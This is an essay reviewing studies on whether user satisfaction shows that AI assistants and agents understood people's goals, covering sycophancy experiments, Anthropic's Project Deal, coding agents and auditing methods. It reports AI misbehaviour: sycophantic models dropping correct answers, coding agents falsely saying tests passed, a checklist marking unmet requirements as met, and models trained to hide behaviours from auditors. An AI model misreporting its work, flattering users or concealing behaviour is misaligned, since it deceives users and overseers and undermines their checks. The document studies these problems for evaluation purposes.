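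The researchers first tested the versions without human participants. The versions were about equally accurate on general knowledge questions. The researchers then asked them TruthfulQA questions and had a simulated user argue repeatedly for a wrong answer. At the end, the objective version still gave the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the baseline and 8.7% for the hard-sycophantic version.

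In the first user study, 200 people talked with one of the versions about three policy proposals, such as a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. In the second, 198 other people wrote two emails, such as a complaint about receiving the wrong headphones, and revised them after feedback.

| Version | General knowledge | Accuracy under pressure | Satisfaction compared with the objective version (5-point scale) | Improvement in emails (0 to 5 scale) |
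|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53% | 82% | | 0.34 |
| Baseline | 54% | 60% | +0.64 | 0.29 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 54% | 45% | +0.47 | 0.32 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 54% | 9% | +0.52 | 0.24 |

Anyone who chose among these assistants by satisfaction ratings would reject the most reliable one. The ratings of the other three versions did not differ significantly, so they would also have trouble telling the baseline from a version that abandoned nearly every correct answer. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a difference of a few tenths of a point.

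The same result is mildly encouraging for developers, because making the assistant more sycophantic did not increase users' approval. The baseline already agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time in the researchers' tests, so users may have had as much agreement as they wanted.

No participant in these studies knowingly preferred a wrong answer. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions but satisfaction in policy debates, which often had no right answer. They also can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the objective version expressed it. People who talked to that version rated it less respectful, and they ended 13.9% of discussions less confident in their opinion, compared with 3.6% for the baseline. Losing confidence can be uncomfortable, but it may also be a sign of a useful discussion, much as the physics students' frustration went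 with learning more.

A low rating for an accurate assistant is a misleading signal only if its accuracy helped the user. In the email study, accuracy made no detectable difference. People with the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with seven to nine for the others, but another language model rated their final emails no better. After adjustment for first-draft quality, the objective version's advantage over the baseline could be anywhere from −0.13 to +0.18 points. The typical email improved by only 0.3 points, so a worthwhile benefit is still possible. The task, writing a complaint about headphones, may also have been too easy for candid feedback to matter much.

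### Feeling understood

Asking users whether they felt understood may not detect a misread goal much better than asking whether they were satisfied, though it sounds more direct. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) give reasons for doubt in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. In one of their five experiments, 500 Americans had a short conversation about a personal situation with each of three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o: a sycophantic one that affirmed the user's views, a neutral one that took no side and a challenging one that questioned those views. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected by chance.

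Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. All three versions had the same instructions about tone, which avoids one of the problems in Naveed and Fain's study. However, the researchers then stripped affirming language from the neutral version's replies in a second step, which may have made those replies sound colder as well as less agreeable.

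The three versions were the same model given the same situation, so the sycophantic one had no better information about what the user wanted. It could still have served some users better. Someone who wants sympathy after a terrible day may be right to feel that the agreeable version understood her. But someone deciding whether to leave her job would presumably want to know about any flaw in her plan, and the agreeable version can make her feel understood without mentioning it.

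Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, found a similar effect for warmth. They altered the internal workings of the language model Llama-3.1-70B to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user, for example by joking, claiming to have feelings and talking about itself. Over four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions every weekday. Those with a relationship-seeking version felt about 10 points more connected and understood, on a 100-point scale, than those with a relationship-avoiding one.

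Only some of the models in this trial could draw on earlier conversations with the user. Users whose model could not still rated the relationship-seeking versions about 13 points more personalised, so they felt that the model was adapting to them even though it had no record of who they were.

In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind gave some models real information about their users. The study had 992 people seek relationship advice on five consecutive days. One group's model received a summary of a long questionnaire each user had filled in about their life and personality, another's received summaries of the user's earlier conversations, and a third's received nothing. People recognised that the informed models had more information about them, but rated those models no more useful, competent or appropriate than the uninformed one.

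Perhaps the information didn't help. Knowing a woman's hobbies may not improve advice about a quarrel with her brother, and Akbulut and colleagues did not check whether models given the information understood users' aims any better. Still, a user's sense of being understood seems to depend a good deal on how warm and agreeable the model is, so it is weak evidence that the model has understood them.

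### Liking an assistant and doing well

Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial rated relationship-seeking models 7 points more engaging and 5 points more likeable on average, but no more helpful. The gap in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth. Developers who ask for ratings after a single conversation would overestimate how much people will enjoy such a model after a month. Participants also preferred moderate warmth to a lot of it.

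After four weeks, the participants answered standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connections and general well-being. Relationship-seeking models, though more enjoyable, made no detectable difference to the results. For emotional health, the estimated effect was zero, and the confidence interval ruled out an effect in either direction larger than about a twentieth of a standard deviation. However, these models did make people sadder when the conversations ended each week and more eager to seek AI companionship in future.

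Asking users how helpful a model is, instead of how much they like it, may still give misleading ratings. Kirk and colleagues' participants distinguished between the two, but participants in another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments did not. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either had no AI conversations or discussed personal matters with one of the three versions of GPT-4o. The researchers chose topics in which the user had done something unwise or was considering it, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. Users of the sycophantic version rated their conversations as more helpful than users of the neutral version did, and were more eager to act on the advice. Rating a conversation as helpful means judging its effects, which users had little chance to observe before they gave their ratings.

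By the end, users of the sycophantic version were less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale). They did not spend less time with other people, and their mood was no different. Ibrahim and colleagues think the sycophantic version made friends and family seem less understanding by comparison. Both groups felt more understood by people than by the AI, but the gap was 0.56 points for users of the neutral version and 0.13 for users of the sycophantic one.

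The fall in social satisfaction is small, and it was an exploratory result, not one of the study's main tests. Ratings of social satisfaction can also mislead, like any other satisfaction ratings. Someone who has got used to an assistant that never disagrees may rate her friends lower even though they are as kind as ever. Her reduced contentment would still be a real loss, but a different one from losing her friends.

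Evidence over longer periods is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) twice surveyed users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, about a year apart. People who kept using the characters heavily or confiding in them tended to have lower well-being, mostly because they spent less time with other people in person. But 63% of participants did not take the second survey, and the study did not assign people to different levels of use, so loneliness may have led some of them to use the chatbots.

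### Agents that traded for their principals

Users have less control over an agent that acts without consulting them than over an assistant whose advice they can ignore. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small market in which AI agents bought and sold employees' belongings. Claude interviewed 69 employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. Their answers became the instructions for agents that advertised items, haggled and closed deals in a workplace chat channel, where the employees couldn't intervene. In the market whose deals counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

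Anthropic also ran three copies of the market for research. In the real market and one of the copies, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of having an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The employees then saw their results from all four markets and answered a survey, without knowing which market was real or how the markets differed.

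| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.1 more |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Fairness of deals (1 to 7, where 4 is fair to both sides) | 4.05 against 4.06 |
| Satisfaction with deals (1 to 7) | 0.2 higher, not distinguishable from zero |
| Preferred result, among people who had each model once | 17 preferred Opus, 11 preferred Haiku |

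The average price was about $20, so having the weaker agent cost people roughly an eighth of each item's price. In one case, the same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The price differences may be somewhat overstated, because Opus agents could also have been better at finding promising deals. The extra deals are harder to value, since a person may lose little by missing a purchase such as 19 ping-pong balls.

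Anthropic's conclusion that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage goes slightly beyond the evidence. Of the 28 people who could compare the two models, 61% preferred Opus's result, but with so few people, the true figure could be anywhere from about 42% to 76%. The difference in satisfaction is similarly uncertain and could be as large as 0.7 points.

It isn't surprising that the fairness ratings were the same, because $38 and $65 both sound like reasonable prices for a ten-year-old bike in need of repair, and a seller who hears only one of them has no reason to feel cheated. The employees could compare four results side by side, while most customers would see only one. But each employee made only five or six deals per market, so the weaker agent would have cost a typical employee perhaps $10 to $15 in total. People might well notice a similar percentage loss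 if the agent were selling their house.

The employees also filled in the survey before any goods changed hands, and the real market used only Opus. Nobody received anything that Haiku had bought, so employees rated its deals based on what they saw on a screen.

### Weak bargaining and misread goals

Both models worked from the same interview, but Haiku gave way sooner. Most of the difference between them has nothing to do with understanding. The seller of the folding bike presumably wanted a good price, and nothing suggests that Haiku thought otherwise. If she was pleased with the $38, her satisfaction was a poor guide to how well the agent had served her, but it was not a false sign that the agent had understood her goal.

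People gave their agents different instructions on how to negotiate. One employee told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first", while another wanted his colleagues to think of him as nice and "not a haggler". Aggressive instructions had no detectable effect on the chance of selling an item or on the price that buyers paid. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more in their interviews. Once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices, the effect of the instructions was no longer distinguishable from zero.

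This could mean that the agents ignored or misunderstood the instructions, or that they followed them and hard bargaining didn't work. Anthropic favours the second explanation, because agents could follow even peculiar instructions closely. One employee asked his agent to act like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it tipped its dusty hat and wiped away a tear while haggling over the folding bike. That is good evidence that the agent understood the style he wanted, but weaker evidence that agents understood people's priorities, such as how much money someone would give up to be thought generous.

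Prices can also be misleading about those priorities. If the man who didn't want to haggle sold a lamp for $5 less than he could have got, his agent may have understood him perfectly, but an analysis of prices would count the $5 as a loss.

The clearest candidate for a misread goal in Project Deal is one agent's purchase of a snowboard for an employee who already owned the same model. Anthropic found it uncanny how accurately the agent had judged his preferences, and the snowboard was an excellent guess about his taste. But the interview had been short, he had no chance to object, and the agent evidently did not know that he had no use for a second one. Goods changed hands only in the real market, so his agent must have been Opus, the better bargainer. A lower price would have made the snowboard a better deal, but he still would not have needed it.

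## When approval can reveal a misread goal

An employee whose agent buys him a snowboard he already owns can see the mistake as soon as the snowboard arrives. In most of the other cases, people had less evidence to judge by. The table shows what they could see, what researchers measured independently of their approval, and whether the agent had misread the goal. The last column shows how strong the evidence is that the service, rather than differences between the people involved, caused the result.

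| Case | What the principal could see | Independent measure | Did the agent misread the goal? | Did approval bring a reward? | Causal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care | Staff's manner and attention | Deaths | Not measured | Sometimes, in doctors' pay | Weak for single patients, fairly strong for hospitals |
| Emissions tests | Pass or fail | Pass rates when rivals are near | No, inspectors understood and pleased | Yes, in repeat business | Moderate in New York, stronger in Chile |
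| Product ratings | Everyday use | Laboratory tests | Not measured | Usually, in sales | Correlations only |
| Calculus teaching | Marks in the current course | Grades in later courses | Not measured | Not studied | Strong for the teaching, weaker for its link with ratings |
| Physics teaching | How smooth the class felt | A test after the class | Probably not | No | Strong |
| Youth counselling | The counsellor's help and company | Crime, illness, early death | Probably not | No | Random assignment, but the harm is uncertain |
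| Library questions | The answer, but often not whether it was right | Known answers | In a minority of cases | No | Descriptive only |
| Swapped choices | The whole result | The recorded choice | Researchers created the mismatch | No | Strong |
| AI trained on ratings | The answer, but not all its faults | Correctness, or whether a purchase suited the buyer | Mostly not measured | Yes, through training | Strong, but from small experiments |
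| Conversations with Claude | The reply, and sometimes what happened next | Signs of false beliefs or regret | Probably in some cases | Not studied | Weak |
| Trading agents | The price, but not the price they could have had | Prices in copies of the market | Rarely, as far as anyone can tell | No | Strong for prices, weak for satisfaction |

### Evidence about understanding and evidence about welfare

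The swap experiments are the best evidence about misread goals because only they record both a definite mismatch and whether the person objected to it, though nobody in them misread anything by accident. The evidence from librarians and Claude's users is less direct. Librarians sometimes missed what a visitor wanted to know, but researchers didn't match those failures with the visitors' satisfaction. Some of Claude's users probably got confirmation when they wanted the truth, but researchers could only infer this from transcripts.

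The other studies are mainly about welfare. The medical and teaching studies, for example, did not measure what the doctor or lecturer thought the patient or student wanted.

The welfare studies still suggest a limit on what approval can reveal about understanding, because people notice many misreadings only through the harm they do. Suppose a lecturer wrongly believes his students want an easy course, so he teaches them less. If the students can't tell that they learned less, they won't discover his mistake through its effect on their learning. People would be more likely to notice a mistake they can see directly, such as a nursery painted the wrong colour.

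### Two readings with the same visible result

Some misreadings have no effect that the principal can see. Suppose the decorator has two washable paints of the same colour and finish, but only one is low in fumes. He uses the low-fume paint if he understood the woman's request and the other if he misread it. By the time she comes home the smell has gone, and the room looks the same whichever paint he used.

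Her satisfaction now depends on factors such as the colour, the tidiness and her mood, none of which differ between the two cases. If she is satisfied with such a room 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.90 = 1. Each approval multiplies the odds by 1, so a thousand approvals would leave the odds of understanding at 4 to 1.

The same reasoning works when results vary from job to job. If *v* stands for everything the principal can see, then

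P(satisfied | understood) = Σ P(satisfied | *v*) × P(*v* | understood)

where the sum covers everything she might see. The formula for a misread goal is the same, with "misread" in place of "understood". If both readings make every *v* equally likely, the two sums are equal and the ratio is 1. A fussier customer wouldn't help, because her higher standards would lower both sums equally. She would have to see something new, such as the label on the tin.

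*SPEAR* (2026), a set of design principles for AI agents, gives the example of an agent that books a trip and reports that the flight is confirmed. The traveller could get the same message whether or not the booking met her requirements.

### Repeated approvals and trained approvals

In the invented trade where agents understand 80% of goals, one approval has a likelihood ratio of 1.2. If each job gives the principal a new chance to notice a misreading, ten approvals multiply the odds by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2. The odds rise from 4:1 to about 25:1, a probability of 96%. A decorator who painted ten rooms might earn approvals like these if the woman happened to read the paint tin in one room and a guest with asthma slept in another.

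But the same misreading may stay hidden every time. The ratio of 1.2 came from assuming that principals notice one misreading in six. Suppose that the principal would notice those misreadings in every job and would never notice the other five sixths. The probability of ten approvals is then 0.9¹⁰ if the agent understood the goal and 5/6 × 0.9¹⁰ if he misread it. The ratio is still 1.2, the same as for a single approval, so the probability that he understood stays near 83%. The other nine approvals add no evidence because the first already rules out every misreading she could have noticed.

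Training on approval can make even independent approvals weaker evidence that the agent understood the goal. Suppose training raises the satisfaction rate to 95% when the agent understood the goal and 93% when the agent misread it. The ratio of the two rates falls to 0.95 / 0.93, or about 1.02.

| Situation | Probability of understanding after one approval | After ten approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Each job gives a new chance to notice | 83% | 96% |
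| The same misreading stays hidden | 83% | 83% |
| New chances, but training has raised approval | 80% | 83% |
| Both readings look the same | 80% | 80% |

After such training, it would take about 86 independent approvals to raise the probability of understanding to 96%. Objections also become rarer and less informative. One objection now lowers the probability only to 74%, compared with 62% before training. These figures are invented, but training had a similar effect in the reading experiment, where evaluators approved more of the model's wrong answers after training.

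### When the AI is more capable than its principal

An AI that is more capable than its principal will probably misread her goals less often, but it will also do more work that she can't check. Suppose it understands 95% of goals, and its users are satisfied 98% of the time when it understood them and 97.5% of the time when it didn't. One approval then raises the probability that it understood the goal from 95% to 95.02%. In 1,000 tasks, the AI misreads 50 goals, and the user is satisfied in about 49 of those cases.

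Nearly all of a user's confidence would therefore come from the initial 95% figure, and approvals could hardly show whether that figure was right. If the AI understood only 85% of goals, the share of satisfied users would fall by 0.05 percentage points.

An experiment with programmers suggests that less skilled people miss more defects in an AI agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In some tasks, the researchers made the agent write a program that broke a written requirement but passed the automatic checks. Beginners fixed 17% of these silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, but the less experienced participants were not correspondingly less confident. Only six participants were beginners and only seven were advanced. Even the beginners were checking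 short programs that other people could fully understand, but there may be no one who can fully understand the work of an AI that outperforms every expert.

A capable AI could also help with the checking, for example by explaining its choices or writing tests. Some participants asked the agent to do this. But an agent that has misread a requirement may write tests for the wrong thing.

### The case for relying on approval

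People can still make a reasonable case for relying on approval, because objections are informative and users can see many results for themselves. An AI that wants correction, like the one Christiano describes, would also volunteer any information that mattered.

The evidence about objections is the most encouraging. In the swap experiments, people hardly ever rejected something they had really chosen. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found 16,118 problems that developers had objected to in 20,574 real sessions with coding agents. In 27% of these, the agent had misread what the developer wanted. One developer asked for pagination, wanting numbered pages, but got a page that scrolled endlessly.

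In the invented trade, if agents fixed every misreading that principals objected to, they would serve about 833 goals in 1,000 instead of 800. The principals would not have noticed any of the remaining 167 misreadings.

An objection doesn't always show what went wrong, though. Tang and colleagues found that 38% of the problems involved breaking an explicit instruction and 18% involved faulty code (a problem could fall into several categories). A developer who treated every complaint as evidence of a misread goal would usually be mistaken. And sometimes nothing is wrong, as when the physics students complained about the class that taught them more.

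Silence is harder to interpret. Tang and colleagues counted only problems that developers objected to, so their figures leave out any misreadings that went unnoticed. Sharma and colleagues found that users rarely pushed back in conversations where Claude might have been replacing their value judgements with its own. Many of those users had asked for a verdict, so some may have had nothing to object to.

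The second argument, that many results are visible, depends heavily on the task. Participants in the programming experiment readily noticed a fault when it made the automatic checks fail and a comment explained why. When the checks passed, they recognised only 32 of 71 faults. Even if participants never doubted a correct program, they would be only about 1.8 times as likely to have no doubts about a correct program as about a faulty one that passed the checks (1 divided by 39/71).

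In 65 of the 71 cases, participants made some check beyond the required one, but often not a useful one. For example, one program was meant to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the example in the instructions would not. In five cases, participants produced evidence of a defect but didn't realise what it meant. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they failed to fix a defect.

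Conversations with customer service agents can reveal even less. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) had AI agents handle shop and airline requests from simulated customers, and checked mostly from database records whether each request had succeeded. Three people then read 150 of the conversations without knowing the results. Of the conversations they rated as satisfying, 57.5% had failed, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample, so a satisfying rating was almost no evidence of success (likelihood ratio 0.99). Among the conversations with deliberately weakened agents, the one with the highest human rating broke off before the agent had finished the task.

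The raters were onlookers, whereas a real customer would eventually notice that her refund hadn't arrived. In a second comparison, when an AI judge saw only the conversation and rated how it felt, its approval had a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. The ratio was about 2.7 when the judge also saw the customer's goal and the agent's actions, and was asked to consider whether the request had succeeded. Because both the instructions and the evidence differed, seeing more may not explain all of the improvement.

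*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of real failures, found that in 114 of 152 incidents involving less autonomous agents, the error was in a result that looked correct. The study selected incidents in which people had failed to catch or repair an error, so hidden errors are probably less common among mistakes in general.

### Whether an AI would volunteer its mistakes

Current agents often don't report their mistakes. In the coding sessions, agents misreported their own work in 23% of the problems, for example by saying that tests had passed when they hadn't. Of the 1,504 problems that were visibly resolved, agents corrected only 3% without being told. That figure is probably too low, because the data leaves out any mistake that an agent fixed before the developer objected.

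*When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports a similar problem from preliminary trials of agents that operate a computer. In the most common error, the agent did something different from what it described. In three trials, participants saw an unexpected result but overlooked the original error, because the agent kept working and they expected it to correct itself. Trusting an AI to report its mistakes can therefore make people less likely to look for them.

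Christiano's argument concerns an AI that truly wants correction, and nobody has shown that these agents do. Even an AI that did would have to know which of its assumptions mattered. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) describes an agent that looked up ticket prices in Seattle. The agent assumed that the visitor lived in Washington state when a children's museum listed all its prices on one page, but assumed that she didn't when an aquarium required residents to tick a box. It could have mentioned either assumption, but an agent makes many such choices, and confirming them all could be as much work for the user as looking up the prices herself.

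### Stating the goal before acting

An agent can reveal a misreading by saying what it thinks the principal wants. If the decorator says "I'll use the tough one that you can scrub", the woman can ask about fumes. In an example from *SPEAR*, an agent explains that it prefers LaGuardia airport because it is closer to the traveller's starting point. She replies that JFK is fine if it saves her at least $100, and the agent changes its criteria before booking anything.

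Approval can reveal a misread goal only if the agent states the relevant assumption and the principal recognises it as wrong. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested whether people notice flaws in a plan. An AI assistant showed 248 people its plans for six everyday tasks, three of them flawed, and asked whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result. Among those who couldn't edit the plans, about 87% trusted the flawed plans and about 87% trusted the correct ones. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1, which means their trust gave almost no evidence of whether a plan was correct.

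In one task, the user wanted to buy euros and sell dollars. The plan put both transactions into a single step, and the assistant carried out only one of them. Most people had trusted the plan, which is understandable, because the problem was how the assistant would interpret it. The flawed plans were also for different and riskier tasks, so the comparison isn't exact. Letting people edit the plans slightly lowered the plans' average quality, because some people made correct plans worse.

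Asking people to think harder about a plan has had mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks and planted errors in three of the tasks. Some participants were asked to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some to consider what would happen if a step changed, some to do both, and some to do neither. Those who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, significantly fewer than those who considered changes. But they didn't do significantly better than people who got no prompt, and their feedback was less accurate in an analysis that adjusted for individual differences. Participants found the question about changes more helpful, although the group that got it accepted the most flawed drafts.

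Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested listing the agent's requirements and assumptions after it had finished. Twelve people judged whether its answers were correct, sometimes with the list and sometimes without. They were right 77% of the time with the list and 73% without it, too small a difference to mean much. With the list, they found errors faster but were more confident when they wrongly accepted an answer (4.8 against 3.6 on a 7-point scale). The list showed a green tick beside each requirement the agent had classified as met, including some that it hadn't met.

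It takes little effort for an agent to state the goal as it understands it, and doing so can catch misreadings that inspecting the result would not reveal. Approval of that statement is still weak evidence that the agent understood the goal if people approve almost any plan that looks sensible.

### Planting known mismatches

Developers can measure how strongly an approval indicates understanding by planting misreadings and counting how many users notice. Wu did this with swapped answers, and Dissanayake and colleagues did it with faulty programs. In the invented trade, a test with 100 planted misreadings would typically place the likelihood ratio between about 1.1 and 1.35, which is precise enough to show that one approval is weak evidence that the agent understood the goal.

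The same method can measure understanding directly. In *Beyond Oracle Communication*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026) build tasks in which a simulated user asks for something slightly different from what she wants. They start with a task that has definite requirements, such as a product's features and maximum price, then omit or change one of them in the request. Two AI judges must agree on what changed, and the researchers run both versions to confirm that the change affects the outcome as expected. Because they know the true goal, they can test whether an agent discovers it.

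Agents did better when they interacted with the user more effectively, but still did far worse than when they knew the true goal. The simulated users lose patience if an agent asks too many questions, and a question can lead them to change their minds without saying so. Real people may behave differently, though the researchers found similar communication failures in a deployed product.

Planted misreadings show only how well users notice the kinds someone thought to plant. In the programming experiment, participants fixed 75% of the defects in one task but only 8% in another, so a developer could get very different detection rates by choosing different defects. People also become more watchful once they know about the test. After participants saw their first results, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%.

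That extra care may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, compared with 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Developers who plant errors in real users' work must also tell the users afterwards and correct the errors, which limits how often they can do it.

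### Expert audits and outcome measures

An expert can catch faults that the principal can't see. If one job in six contains a misreading that the principal has missed, an expert who recognises every such misreading has a 97% chance of finding at least one by checking 20 random jobs. If only one job in 1,000 contains one, checking 100 random jobs gives less than a 10% chance.

Real auditors miss things. Even the advanced programmers left 43% of the silent defects unfixed. An auditor also has to know what the principal wanted. A paint expert can test the fumes in a nursery, but only the woman can tell him that fumes were her concern, so he should ask her before inspecting the work.

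When an AI is too capable for human experts to check, developers may need other AI systems as auditors. *AuditBench* (2026) tests this approach on 56 language models that researchers trained to have hidden behaviours. Many of the models had also learned not to admit to them. An AI investigator's success at discovering the behaviours varied greatly with how the researchers had trained the model. Tools that worked well by themselves often didn't help the investigator. The project offers a way to measure how much an auditor misses, although a hidden behaviour is not the same as a misread goal.

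Outcome measures can detect harm that neither the principal nor an expert noticed. When Bodhwani and colleagues deliberately weakened one of their agents, the share of requests it completed fell from 66% to 5%, a drop visible in the database, but satisfaction hardly changed.

But outcomes often arrive too late, and a bad one may have nothing to do with a misread goal. A measured outcome can also leave out something the principal cares about. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) describes a simulated user who asked for a simple dinner made from a shop's buy-one-get-one offers. The agent replied with several alternatives, including pork chops or steak with bacon or sausage. The reply met three of the four items on the researchers' checklist, but the user gave it 2 out of 5 and complained about the list of options. The user's dissatisfaction revealed more about the misreading in this case than the checklist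 did, so there is good reason to collect both.

### Keeping the check out of training

These checks become less reliable if developers train the AI to pass them. An agent rewarded whenever people accept its stated goal could learn to state goals that people accept. If it is penalised for every misreading an auditor finds, it may learn to avoid only the kinds that auditors recognise. *AuditBench* found that hidden behaviours were harder to discover in models that had been trained more effectively not to confess to them.

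An experiment by Wu shows that a score can keep improving after it stops measuring anything useful. Wu used each of the reward models trained on partly reversed human choices to pick the best of up to 64 answers. When half the choices were reversed, the reward model's scores for the selected answers still rose as the number of answers to pick from grew, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have seen steady progress. But a second reward model, trained on the original choices, scored the selected answers no higher than random ones.

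An independent check would have caught this. Wu's second model was not fully independent because it also learned from human choices, so it would share any mistake that people consistently make. Planted misreadings, audits and outcomes are safer checks because they don't depend on what users notice.

A developer who keeps a check separate from training can't train the AI directly on the errors the check finds. A sensible compromise is to use some audited jobs for training and reserve others for testing. The reserved jobs lose their value as a test if developers use them too often. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of an agent on the same 100 jobs and releases the one with the fewest misreadings. If every version misreads an average of 17 goals in 100, the luckiest will probably misread only about 10 in this test. On 100 new jobs, that version would misread about 17.
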